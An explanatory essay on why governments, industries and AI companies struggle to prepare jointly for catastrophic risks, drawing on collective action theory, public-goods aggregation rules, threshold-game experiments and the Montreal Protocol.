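# Why nations, industries and AI companies struggle to prepare together for catastrophic risks

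## Why preparing together is a collective action problem

Some disasters are too large, or spread too easily, for one government, industry or company to deal with alone. Examples include pandemics, climate change, large nuclear accidents, failures that spread through shared computer systems and, more recently, failures of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks* (Boyd and Wilson, 2021) calls the most severe risks "global catastrophic risks", meaning events that could kill a tenth or more of the human population or do trillions of dollars of damage.

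Preparedness consists of the plans, stockpiles, staff and agreed procedures that are in place before a disaster and reduce its damage. A country can build much of this alone, but it needs shared anticipation to detect an outbreak in a foreign hospital or a fault in a model that a foreign company is still testing. Shared anticipation means that several parties look for dangers together, tell each other what they find, and agree on what the findings mean before harm occurs.

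Parties often fail to prepare together for catastrophic risks even when they have every reason to want to. Covid-19 killed millions of people. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) put its economic damage in the tens of trillions of dollars and blame the world's poor preparation partly on failures of cooperation. The theory of collective action, which studies why groups do or don't act on interests their members share, explains a large share of such failures, though not all.

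### Looking, telling, agreeing and paying

Shared anticipation has four steps. First, someone has to look for the danger, which means paying for laboratories that test samples or engineers who try to make a model misbehave. Second, whoever finds something has to tell the others. An honest warning often brings a reporting penalty, a loss such as a travel ban or a damaged reputation. The party that gave the warning bears this loss, while everyone else gets the benefit. Third, the parties have to agree on what the signs mean, and a few unexplained cases of pneumonia or one odd test result can justify either alarm or calm. Fourth, they have to settle who pays how much for preparation, and then pay it.

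Any of these can fail while the others work. A laboratory might detect an outbreak and not report it, governments might argue about a warning they have all received, or everyone might agree on the danger but no one provide the money.

Dafoe and colleagues divide the difficulties of pandemic preparedness along similar lines. Governments need to understand one another well enough to agree on how to share the cost fairly, when both the expected harm and the ability to pay are uneven and hard to estimate. They need to share information they would rather keep private, such as the state of their hospitals. They have to honor their promises in a crisis, when each is under great pressure to keep its supplies at home. And someone has to build institutions that members accept as legitimate and competent.

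In 2024 the UN surveyed more than 1,100 people from governments, business, universities and civil society in 136 countries about 28 global risks (UN, 2025). Respondents saw identifying risks as the greatest strength of international institutions. The UN report lists several barriers to joint action: mistrust, gaps in information, and a lack of prioritisation, consensus-building and accountability. Most of these arise after a risk has been identified. The survey measured perceptions, however, and an institution may seem good at identifying risks simply because nobody has yet noticed the ones it missed.

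### Olson's argument about groups

The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation of why parties who would all gain from preparation still fail to contribute to it. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he argued that rational, self-interested people will not act to achieve their common interest unless their group is quite small, or they are forced to act or separately rewarded for it. He held that this is true even when they agree unanimously about the goal and how to reach it. His argument contradicted the assumption, held by many social scientists of his time, that a group with a common interest would act on it much as a single person would.

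The argument depends on the idea of a public good. Olson defined this as a good that, if any member of a group consumes it, cannot feasibly be kept from the others, so even those who did not pay for it benefit. National defence is the usual example. Free riding is enjoying such a good while leaving its cost to others. Olson compared the problem to a competitive market, where all the firms would get the higher price they want if they all produced less. But a small firm that cuts its own output loses sales and the price falls anyway, so every firm goes on producing. A lobby that campaigns for the whole industry has the same problem when it asks those firms for money.

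Olson considered the objection that a sensible member will contribute because, if he does not, others will follow his example and the whole effort will collapse. He answered that in a large group nobody notices one missing contribution, so nobody changes plans. He also pointed out that even the state, which has the support of patriotism, a common culture and the evident usefulness of law and order, still has to levy taxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives the example of air pollution, where one person's restraint makes no noticeable difference and societies pass laws to force people to pollute less.

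The size of a group and of its members affects whether anyone will pay for a shared benefit. Suppose a measure costs 1 and produces benefits worth 3, spread evenly over the group. In a group of two, each member gets 1.5 and would pay the full cost itself. In a group of ten, each gets 0.3 and none would. But if one of the ten is so large that it gets 1.2 of the 3, it will pay and the other nine will ride free. Olson called this a "surprising tendency for the 'exploitation' of the great by the small". It matters for preparedness because a few rich states often have the most to lose. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) uses Olson's term "privileged group" for parties that gain enough from a public good to supply it whatever others do, and suggests that great powers may sometimes be in this position on AI safety.

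Olson's claim is too strong as a prediction. Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist best known for her work on shared resources, notes that it came to be called the "zero contribution thesis". In practice, people do contribute. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) starts from the observation that far less free riding occurs than traditional theory predicts. A safer reading of Olson is that voluntary effort will usually fall short of what the group would want, and that the shortfall increases as the group grows.

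### Two problems that look alike

Suppose ten states can each contribute to a common safeguard or stay out. Contributing costs a state 1 and gives every state, including the contributor, a benefit of 0.3. Each contribution brings the group 3, but the contributor gets back 0.3 and so loses 0.7, whatever the other nine do. If the other nine all contribute, a state ends with 2 by joining them and 2.7 by staying out. If none of them contributes, it ends with −0.7 by contributing and 0 by staying out. So every state stays out and ends with 0, although each would have had 2 if all had contributed.

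Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if everyone had cooperated.

The incentives change if each state instead receives 3 when all ten contribute, and nothing if even one fails to. A state that contributes alongside the nine others ends with 2, while staying out would leave it with 0. Free riding is no longer attractive, because a state that stays out loses the benefit too. But each state may still doubt that the others will contribute, and it loses 1 if it contributes and another does not. If p is the probability that the other nine all contribute, contributing is worth 3p − 1 on average and staying out is worth 0. A state therefore does better by contributing only when p exceeds one third.

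The one-third threshold is hard to meet because all nine other states must contribute. If each is 90% reliable, independently of the rest, the chance that all nine contribute is 0.9⁹, or 39%, and contributing is just worth it. At 85% each, the chance falls to 23%, and a cautious state would stay out, even though every state wants the project to succeed and each will very probably do its part. The break-even reliability is about 88.5%, and with twenty states it would be about 94%. If the others give a single member less than a one-in-three chance of contributing, that is enough to make the project fail, even if they are certain of everyone else.

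Preparing together is an assurance problem, in which each party will do its share only if it expects the others to do theirs. In the traditional illustration, which goes back to Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone, and each wonders whether another will leave his post to chase a passing hare. Two outcomes are stable, everyone contributing and no one contributing, and which one occurs depends on what the parties expect of each other. Those expectations become even shakier when the parties are uncertain about the catastrophe threshold, the point at which too little joint effort brings on the disaster. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes frontier AI as exposed to the same weakness.

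The two problems need different remedies. In an assurance problem, information can be enough. If the ten states can watch each other's preparations, or contribute in small instalments that all can check, p rises and cooperation sustains itself. In a prisoner's dilemma the same openness achieves little, because a state that is certain the other nine will contribute still gains 0.7 by staying out. The payoffs themselves have to change, and Olson's coercion and separate rewards are ways to change them. Suppose the nine contributors can take 1 from a state that stays out, for instance by withdrawing a trade advantage. Staying out then brings 1.7, less than the 2.0 for contributing. But if no other state contributes, none will impose the penalty, and staying out is still the better choice. The penalty has turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance problem, so the states must still come to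 trust one another.

When a government says it will act once others do, it is hard to tell whether it sincerely fears being left to act alone or wants a respectable way to free ride. Blomquist and colleagues describe relations between states over AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state hesitates to spend on safety when it fears that a competitor will put the same resources into offensive capabilities or economic advantage. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates races from collective action problems, and includes in the second group cases where everyone involved agrees that a safety measure would help but they still don't adopt it. In some of those cases, the parties may well need reassurance more than punishment.

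### How separate efforts add up

In the ten-state example, the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance problem differ only in the rule that turns individual contributions into a common benefit. The economist Jack Hirshleifer made such rules a subject of study in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983). Economists had generally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes, and Hirshleifer added two other rules.

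Under the sum rule, every contribution counts equally, wherever it comes from. In a pooled reserve of masks and medicines, for example, another crate from any country makes the reserve one crate larger.

A weakest-link good is one whose level is set by the party that contributes least. Containment of an outbreak is the standard example, since nine careful countries gain little if the tenth lets the disease spread. A best-shot good is one that a single successful contributor can supply to all. A vaccine design is of this kind. Once one laboratory has a design that works and publishes it, a second adds little. (The doses are another matter; a dose that one person receives is a dose that nobody else can have.)

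Under the sum rule, the amount of the good is the sum of the ten states' contributions. Under the weakest-link rule it is the smallest contribution, and under the best-shot rule it is the largest. The table shows what one state ends up with under each rule. A state that contributes still gives up 1, and under the best-shot rule one contribution is enough to give every state 3.

| Rule | The state's choice | The other nine all contribute | None of the other nine contributes |
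|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Contributes | 2.0 | −0.7 |
| Sum | Stays out | 2.7 | 0 |
| Weakest link | Contributes | 2 | −1 |
| Weakest link | Stays out | 0 | 0 |
| Best shot | Contributes | 2 | 2 |
| Best shot | Stays out | 3 | 0 |

The best-shot rows show a different problem. Any state would rather supply the good itself than go without, but it would much prefer that another state supplied it. A state stays out if it thinks the chance that at least one other will act is above two thirds. When ten identical states cannot consult each other, the equilibrium is for each to contribute with a probability of about 11.5%. In roughly three cases out of ten, nobody contributes, because each state is leaving it to the others.

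Hirshleifer concluded that the shortfall of public goods is considerably less severe under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, and more severe under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer later tested this in the laboratory, and their results matched the theory under all three rules. However, their players chose in sequence, and a player who can see what an earlier one gave has less to fear than the ten states above.

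A weakest-link good, whose level depends on the smallest contribution, can go unsupplied even when nobody free-rides. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg analyse such goods when each participant's cost of contributing is private. They find several possible equilibria, and even the best of them is inefficient. Some participants also cannot contribute. A poor country without laboratories is a weak link in disease surveillance however much it wants to help, so it makes sense for its richer neighbours to pay for the laboratories.

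Real cases rarely fit one of the three rules exactly. Cornes (2007) places "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods between the extremes of weakest link and best shot. Containment is probably a weaker-link good, since one bad performer does great harm but doesn't make all other effort worthless. A single danger can also involve several rules. A pandemic calls for surveillance everywhere, pooled reserves and a vaccine. Blomquist and colleagues find a similar mixture in AI safety: common standards for assessing safety, which need broad participation; basic monitoring wherever anyone develops or deploys AI, since unsafe work in one place can endanger everyone; and technical breakthroughs, such as methods for proving that a system behaves as intended, which one team could make for everyone. An institution that is good at concentrating money on a breakthrough may do nothing to make the least careful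 developer's work safer.

Hirshleifer used the weakest-link rule to explain the extraordinary unselfishness that historians have often observed during disasters. When a community's survival may depend on each person doing his duty, no one gains by shirking. Preparation happens before a disaster, when this dependence is much harder to see, so we should not expect people to contribute to it as unselfishly.

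### Companies, industries and states

Dafoe and colleagues note that cooperation problems arise between people, between organisations and between states. The payoffs can look the same at every level, but the levels differ in who can change them.

AI companies in the same country struggle to prepare together. According to Blomquist and colleagues, markets may supply too little AI safety because the company bears the cost while much of the benefit goes to others. Mengesha adds that companies gain market share by moving fast, whereas the ability to absorb a shock benefits everybody. Companies also have reason to keep their emergency plans vague, because a written trigger for action limits managers' choices and weakens the company's position with regulators and rivals. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lists further obstacles to spontaneous coordination, including distrust between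 competitors, the difficulty of making commitments credible, and antitrust law, which forbids collusion and makes lawyers wary of any agreement to hold back a product. But because these companies share a legal system, a court can enforce contracts between them, and a regulator can impose the same duty on all of them so that none loses ground by complying. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* even argues that a mandate might raise the companies' profits by sparing them the collapse of public trust that would follow a disaster.

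Industries often have no common regulator. A hospital, a power company and a cloud provider may depend on one another but answer to three different authorities. Mengesha points out that no single actor has authority over AI laboratories, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies together. Organisations that each perfect their own plan can duplicate work, adopt incompatible procedures, or leave a gap that each assumed another would fill. In one of Mengesha's scenarios, a cyber-attack ends by disabling the safety procedures of a biological laboratory. The people who understand the cyber-attack have probably never met the people who understand the laboratory. A national government can order such industries to prepare together, provided that someone in it sees how they are connected.

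No authority can tax states to pay for shared preparation. Each government is sovereign and can refuse a treaty, and Blomquist and colleagues describe states as particularly reluctant to accept authority above their own. If one country tightens its rules, developers can move to another, which Blomquist and colleagues call regulatory flight. Compliance is hard to check; *The AI Risk Spectrum* raises the possibility that a country signs an agreement and carries on through classified programmes. Sharing knowledge is also riskier between states, because safety research and capability research overlap, and a government may fear that a shared safety method will strengthen a rival. Poorer countries worry that safety requirements written by leading countries will slow their own development.

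Only a few states host frontier AI developers, which is an advantage because Olson's pessimism was about large groups. But these states are rivals, and Blomquist and colleagues warn that a great power acting alone, even for safety, may add to the race. One way to cooperate without a world government is polycentric governance, in which many overlapping bodies each make rules for part of a problem.

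### Failures of attention and capacity

This section has so far considered parties that see the danger and can act, but lack a sufficient reason to. Often, parties do not see the danger, or could not act if they did. Boyd and Wilson, writing about New Zealand, list seven problems in governing extreme risks: anticipation, centralisation (bringing scattered information together), coordination, politicisation, transparency, adaptation and accountability. They attribute these problems to quite different kinds of causes.

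Some of the obstacles to preparing together come from incentives. Coordination suffers because markets tend to undersupply global public goods and there is a lack of international law that takes extreme risks seriously. Politicisation is also an incentive problem. Elections come too soon for long-term plans to be rewarded, and officials worry about how a frank risk assessment will look when it is published. That worry also partly explains the poor transparency. Accountability fails when no person or office is responsible for a risk that cuts across departments, and the future people who would suffer most have no say.

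Anticipation and centralisation are largely about attention. Boyd and Wilson mention short-term thinking, failures of imagination, and people's difficulty with small probabilities. Each department looks at the risks in its own field, and nobody compares risks across fields. Adaptation is more a matter of capacity. Institutions are better at defending their procedures than at examining them, there are too few analytic tools for cases where past experience gives no guide, and departments are busy with daily work.

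Free riding cannot explain the gaps in New Zealand's own pandemic plan, because a better plan would have protected New Zealanders first, whatever other governments did. The plan covered influenza but not coronaviruses, although experts had called coronaviruses a "time bomb" after the SARS outbreak. Decision makers had not considered border closure and managed quarantine, the measures the country ended up relying on. When a party fails to prepare even though it would have gained by preparing alone, the cause is more likely to be a lack of attention or capacity than the logic Olson described.

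The kinds of problem reinforce each other. A government that expects to be penalised for reporting an outbreak has some reason not to look too hard for one, and after a few years it may no longer have the staff who could. Boyd and Wilson do not measure how much each of the seven problems contributes, and their evidence comes mostly from one country, so the problems' relative importance remains a matter of judgement. They favour a parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks, who would be independent of the election cycle and work with a committee of Parliament. Such a commissioner might have asked, years before Covid-19, why the plan dealt only with influenza, but would have had no power to make another government report an outbreak sooner.

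## Experiments on avoiding a shared catastrophe

Unlike the ten states in the earlier examples, people often don't decide by cold calculation or know exactly how much effort is enough. Since 2008, researchers have tested when people manage to avert a shared disaster by giving groups of volunteers real money and a simulated disaster that they can avoid only together. Most of these researchers had climate change in mind, but the games also suit other dangers with a catastrophe threshold. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, mentions antibiotic resistance, where resistant strains take over once use of a drug passes a critical level.

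### A known target

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, devised the game that most later experiments adapt. Six players each received €40. In each of ten rounds, they could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. They could not talk, but after each round everyone saw what the others had paid. If the account held at least €120 at the end, the players kept whatever money they had left. If it held less, each player lost all their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group's experimental condition.

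At 90%, five of ten groups reached the target and the others came close. At 50%, one group in ten reached it, and at 10% none did.

The failures at 10% and 50% risk are less alarming than they look, because paying for protection lowered a player's expected payoff at 10% and made no difference to it at 50%. A player who pays an equal share of the target, €20, has €20 left. If he pays nothing and the group fails, he can expect to keep an average of €36 at 10% risk, €20 at 50% and €4 at 90%. Hurlstone, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperation studies of catastrophe avoidance*, a review of this research, conclude that people must believe the risk is high before they will cooperate, but that this belief alone is not enough. The results at 90% risk support the second point, because half the groups failed even though every player stood to gain from success.

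Barrett thinks the ban on communication is to blame. At a 90% risk the game is an assurance problem, and he argues that a treaty could solve it easily. Suppose a treaty asks each of six countries for €20. If one country leaves, the other five do best to cut their joint payment from €100 to €84. The outsider must then contribute €36 or face the disaster, and either way it can expect to end with about €4. It would have kept €20 by staying in, so no country wants to leave.

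Tavoni and colleagues tested the effect of communication in 2011, in a version of the game that Hurlstone and colleagues describe in their review. Players had a 50% risk of losing their remaining money if their group missed the target. They had to pay €2 in each of the first three rounds before choosing freely. Half the groups reached the target without communicating, and 70% did when players could announce non-binding pledges. Even the groups that could not communicate did much better than Milinski's at the same risk, possibly because of the compulsory payments. After those payments, a player with €34 left and €14 still to pay ends with €20 if the group succeeds, but can expect only €17 if everyone stops paying.

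### An uncertain threshold

Governments seldom know exactly how much effort will be enough. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) built on their 2012 experiment to study how this uncertainty affects cooperation. Ten players each had €11 to buy chips to contribute to the group. A player's first ten chips cost 10 cents each, and the next ten cost €1 each. Each contributed chip paid every player 5 cents. Each player also had a separate fund of €20, and lost €15 of it if the group's total fell below the threshold. Before contributing, players proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

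When everyone knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten groups reached it. In the 2012 experiment the pair also made the size of the loss uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20, and all ten groups reached the threshold. When they fixed the loss again but let the threshold lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, nine groups contributed too little to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and the tenth contributed enough for a 7% chance.

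A short derivation explains the difference. Let the disaster cost each of n players an amount X, and let the threshold be equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of width W. Once the group's total is inside that range, one more unit of effort lowers the probability of disaster by 1/W. The unit saves its contributor X/W on average, and it saves the group nX/W. If the unit costs c, cooperation fails when

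X/W < c < nX/W,

because the group as a whole would gain from the extra unit but no single player gains by paying for it.

In the experiment X was 15, n was 10 and an expensive chip cost 1. With a range of width 100, an extra chip saves its contributor €0.15 and the group €1.50, so the cost of €1 lies between the two. With a range of width 10, the same chip saves its contributor €1.50, and buying it is in his own interest. The dividing line is where X/W equals c, at a width of 15. (The 5 cents that each chip pays back move it to 15.8.)

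On the wrong side of this line, players are strongly tempted to buy fewer chips. When the threshold may be as high as 200, the group is safe only if everyone buys all twenty chips, which leaves each player with €10. A player who doesn't buy his ten expensive chips while the others buy all of theirs ends with €18 on average, because he saves €10 and raises the probability of disaster by only ten percentage points.

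Uncertainty about the size of the loss doesn't create this temptation, because everyone still faces an average loss of €15 if the group falls even one chip short of 150. In the terms of the previous section, avoiding the disaster is an assurance problem when the threshold is known and a prisoner's dilemma when the range of possible thresholds is wide.

Barrett and Dannenberg tested the predicted dividing line with three more ranges. In total, 500 students took part in five conditions, with ten groups in each. All the ranges had the same midpoint.

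| Possible threshold (chips) | Width | An extra chip saves its contributor | Average group total | Players who gave at least what they pledged | Outcome in ten groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | €15, if it is the last one needed | 150.9 | 98% | Eight avoided disaster |
| 145–155 | 10 | €1.50 | 153.5 | 80% | Four were certain to avoid it; six had a chance of 30% to 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | €0.75 | 117.4 | 55% | None avoided it |
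| 135–165 | 30 | €0.50 | 112.9 | 46% | None avoided it |
| 100–200 | 100 | €0.15 | 77.2 | 18% | One had a 7% chance |

The sharp drop comes between widths of 10 and 20, which matches the derivation. Hurlstone and colleagues are more pessimistic about the second row in their review. They compare only the four groups that were certain to escape with the eight in the first row, and conclude that even slight uncertainty is a major obstacle. That seems too pessimistic, because the groups with the narrow range contributed slightly more than those with a known threshold, and the difference in outcomes was not statistically significant. The narrow-range groups also had an awkward total to reach, because ten people cannot split 155 chips equally and some had to volunteer to give one more than others.

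Cooperation isn't guaranteed on the good side of the line either, since an assurance problem can also settle with nobody contributing.

Because the line lies at X/c, doubling the loss also doubles the width of uncertainty that cooperation can withstand. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that some climate catastrophes might be so bad that the expected gain from reducing the risk is infinite. Barrett points out that every country would then want to do as much as it could, whether or not others joined it. But Weitzman's result assumes that there is no limit to how bad a loss can be for those who suffer it. When Barrett drops that assumption, uncertainty about the threshold again causes coordination to fail, and it matters little whether extreme thresholds are very unlikely or only fairly unlikely. By this reasoning, disagreement among AI experts about how much caution is enough would damage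 cooperation more than disagreement about how bad a failure would be.

### How precise a warning has to be

Years of scientific progress in narrowing the range could produce little visible cooperation until the estimate becomes quite precise. Cutting the width from 100 to 20 removes four-fifths of the uncertainty, but an extra chip is still worth only €0.75 to the person who pays €1 for it. In the experiment, groups with the narrower range contributed about 50% more than groups with the wider one, but every group still met with disaster. The outcome changes with the next, much smaller cut, from 20 to 10.

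Such precision may come too late to use. Barrett and Dannenberg note that warning signals of climate tipping points can fail or give false alarms, and that by the time they appear, there may be little left to do except adapt.

In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell tested a warning that arrives halfway through a game. They recruited 750 adults online and put them in groups of five. Each player had 40 tokens and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. A group that missed the threshold lost 90% of its members' remaining tokens. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, a mid-game warning that removed 70% of the uncertainty had no effect, while one that removed 90% more than doubled the probability of avoiding the catastrophe.

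In the newer experiment, groups began with a threshold somewhere between 50 and 150 tokens. After five rounds, some learned that it lay in a higher range, either 135 to 165 or 145 to 155. Contributions then rose sharply, but only 28% of groups given the wider range and 36% of those given the narrower one reached 150 tokens. Among groups that had known from the start that the threshold lay between 100 and 200, 28% reached 150. The differences were not significant. So few groups reached 150 after the warning probably because it came late. A group that had contributed 60 tokens by the halfway point needed 90 more, and the rules allowed it at most 100 more.

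The number of tokens needed for safety also mattered. When the threshold was fixed and known, every group reached 100 tokens, but only 64% reached 150, which took three-quarters of their tokens. All the groups with the tighter warning passed 100 tokens, compared with 80% of those with no warning, though this difference was on the edge of statistical significance. The warning may have helped groups avoid the danger they had first expected, but not the nearer one.

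*‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024) takes the case against thresholds further, arguing that deep uncertainty makes them ineffective for triggering action or setting goals. The experiments support only part of this. An uncertain threshold seems to be a weak motive for cooperation, but Hurlstone and colleagues note that groups facing one have cooperated more than groups facing only gradual damage.

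### Pledges and disapproval

When the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, Barrett and Dannenberg's players pledged an average of 15.8 chips each and gave 7.7. With a known threshold, they pledged 14.7 and gave 15.1. Their answers to a questionnaire suggest why they pledged more but gave less when the threshold was uncertain. Players who knew the threshold mostly used pledges to signal what they meant to do, while those facing the wide range mostly used proposals and pledges to get others to contribute.

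The Paris Agreement on climate change relies on pledges that countries then review in public. The same pair tested this idea in a 2016 study, described in a review by Hurlstone and colleagues. Groups of five faced an uncertain threshold, proposed a target, pledged, contributed, and could then revise their contributions. In three of the four conditions, players also rated one another's conduct, either after the pledges, between the two rounds of contributions, or at the end. In all four, groups proposed less than the amount that would guarantee safety, pledged less than they proposed, and gave less than they pledged. The ratings raised proposals and pledges a little, and raised contributions even less.

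This is expected from the derivation, because disapproval alone takes no money from a player who holds back. In the game with a range of 100, an expensive chip costs €1 and returns 20 cents to its contributor, including the 5 cents that every chip pays. Contributing would be worthwhile only if the penalty for each missing chip were more than 80 cents.

Reputation increases contributions more when money depends on it. In a 2006 experiment by Milinski and others, also covered in the review, players alternated between paying for a climate advertisement and deciding whether to reward one another. A reward cost the giver €1.50 and brought the receiver €3. Players paid much more for the advertisement in rounds where the others could see their payments. Those payments held steady, while the anonymous ones dwindled. But the game had no catastrophe threshold, so it doesn't show how large the rewards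 would have to be to prevent a disaster.

Talking freely may help groups more than exchanging numbers alone. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports better results when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected, even in culturally mixed groups. This communication helped people who were already willing to contribute keep doing so, but it did not sway the real free riders.

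### Unequal players and uncertain deadlines

Real parties differ in wealth and in what they stand to lose. Tavoni and colleagues created inequality by making half the players pay €4 in each of the first three rounds while the other half paid nothing. Without pledges, 20% of the unequal groups reached the target, compared with 50% of the equal ones. With pledges, 60% of the unequal groups reached it, because the richer players could signal early that they would make up the difference and the poorer players believed them.

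Inequality is far more damaging when the poor also bear most of the danger. Burton-Chellew and colleagues gave two players €80 and four players €20, and varied who was more likely to lose their money. According to the review by Hurlstone and colleagues, 63% of these groups reached the target when rich and poor faced the same risk, 75% when the rich faced the higher risk, and only 13% when the poor did. By comparison, 88% of groups of equals reached it. *Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity* (Merhej, Melo and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern in a simulation with learning programs in place of people. The programs at high risk contributed more, but not enough to make up for the lower contributions of those at low risk.

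Setting a nearer goal can help groups reach the final one. Milinski and others added a halfway target of €60, with a smaller possible loss for missing it. A third of all-poor groups then reached the final target, whereas none had without the halfway target. Among groups that mixed rich and poor, the share that reached the final target rose only slightly, from 60% to 67%.

Players may also know how much they must contribute but not how long they have. For *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization*, Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020) repeated Milinski's 90% game in Brussels without mentioning climate. One version lasted exactly ten rounds. In a second, each round from the eighth on had a one-in-three chance of being the last, and in a third, each round from the sixth on had a one-in-five chance. All three versions averaged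 ten rounds.

People who did not know the deadline paid earlier and split the burden less evenly. In successful groups, they tended to match what the others had given in the previous round. An uncertain deadline seems less harmful than an uncertain threshold because the group still knows the required sum and can remove the risk completely by paying it early. Success rates hardly changed in the second version but appeared to fall in the third, where successful groups took until the eighth round on average to reach the required sum. There is a 36% chance that the game has already ended by then.

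Groups were also less likely to succeed when the benefits were delayed. Jacquet and colleagues varied when players would receive the money they were protecting. According to the review, 70% of groups succeeded when the payment came the next day and 36% when it came seven weeks later. No group succeeded when the money went to planting trees for future generations.

### From students to governments

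Most of these players were students, and they risked tens of euros. A government decides for millions of people, with expert advice and the next election in mind, and it will face the same counterparts for decades. The behaviour of students in Magdeburg or Brussels may therefore not predict how a government will act.

The objection to using students is easier to answer than the objection to small stakes. The 750 people in the early-warning experiment were aged 18 to 79, and uncertainty again reduced both their contributions and their success at the higher threshold. It did not reduce contributions at the lower threshold, which Hurlstone and colleagues attribute to a narrower range than in earlier games of this kind. Players could still win at most about £20, so the experiment does little to answer the objection to small stakes.

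A better reply to that complaint is that, in theory, the dividing line depends on the ratio of the loss to the cost of effort, so it stays in the same place if both are a billion times larger. Barrett and Dannenberg derived the line's position from the incentives alone, and their players' behaviour changed where they had predicted. But this reply helps only if governments weigh costs and losses roughly as the model assumes. In *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, Milinski (2015) moved a little closer to international politics by dividing 18 players into six "countries" of three, though a team of three is still very different from a state.

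It is hard to say whether the games understate or overstate governments' chances of success. Governments can sign treaties and restrict trade, which most of the players could not do, so the experiments may understate them. But climate negotiations involve far more than ten parties, who face very unequal risks and must wait decades for the benefits, and success was generally rarer in the experiments that added inequality or delay.

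The exact success rates are not very reliable. Five successes in ten groups are compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 81%, and when the Brussels researchers repeated that condition, about two-thirds of their groups succeeded. The difference between narrow and wide uncertainty is much more reliable, because it is large and follows from the incentives. Applying it to a real danger is harder. Hurlstone and colleagues warn that nobody knows whether a range of 100 tokens resembles the uncertainty countries face, and Barrett and Dannenberg say that estimating their conditions for the real climate will take further research.

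## Ozone and climate treaties

Scientists warned about ozone depletion and climate change well before the worst harm was expected. Governments recognised the dangers in two treaties, the Vienna Convention of 1985 on ozone and the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) of 1992, neither of which set binding limits on emissions. In 1987, governments agreed to binding cuts in the chemicals that destroy ozone, and countries have since stopped making nearly all of them. Greenhouse gas emissions, however, remain near their record high more than thirty years after the UNFCCC.

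### How the Montreal Protocol worked

The ozone layer shields people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, would destroy the layer. One country's CFCs thin it for everyone, so each country had a reason to leave the cuts to others. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. They later tightened this to an almost complete phase-out, with a deadline of 1996 for rich countries.

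The Montreal Protocol would take effect only after ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled substances. A country could therefore ratify early without the risk of making cuts alone. The protocol took effect on 1 January 1989.

Members then had a year to ban CFC imports from non-members, and from 1993 they also banned CFC exports to them. They extended the import ban to products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. They considered adding goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics, but never did. A non-member could escape the bans by showing that it met the protocol's limits.

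Poorer countries that used little of these chemicals got ten extra years to comply. India and China still held back, arguing that rich countries had done the damage and should pay to repair it. In 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Its budget for the first three years was $160 million, rising to $240 million if India and China joined. Both had joined by 1992.

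The switch away from CFCs was possible because chemical companies could develop substitutes. Factories that gave up CFCs could keep making refrigerators, and their customers barely noticed the change.

### Trade bans or cheap substitutes

Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the protocol's designers had changed the game that countries were playing. In the ten-state example from the first section, a state that contributes gives up 1 and gets back 0.3, a net loss of 0.7. Suppose each member's trade ban reduces an outsider's payoff by 0.15. With four members, an outsider loses 0.6 and does better to stay out, but with five it loses 0.75 and does better to join. If the treaty takes effect only when six states have ratified, each of the six has five fellow members from the start, so none gains by leaving. Every further state has a stronger reason to join than the one before,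 so the problem becomes one of coordination rather than free riding.

Payments can bring in states that the trade ban alone would not. A poor state that would have to spend 2 to convert its factories suffers a net loss of 1.7 by joining. It stays out even if all nine other states are members, because their trade bans cost it only 1.35. If the nine together give it 1, it faces the same choice as everyone else. Each of the nine pays about 0.11 and gains 0.3 from the poor state's participation.

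A threat to stop trading with non-members is credible only if members want to carry it out. Barrett argued that they did want to, because without the ban CFC production would have moved to factories in non-member countries. Members hardly had to use the ban, since almost every country joined. He generalised the argument in *Coordination vs. voluntarism and enforcement in sustaining international environmental cooperation* (2016), concluding that states struggle to cooperate voluntarily and to punish free riders, but coordinate fairly easily.

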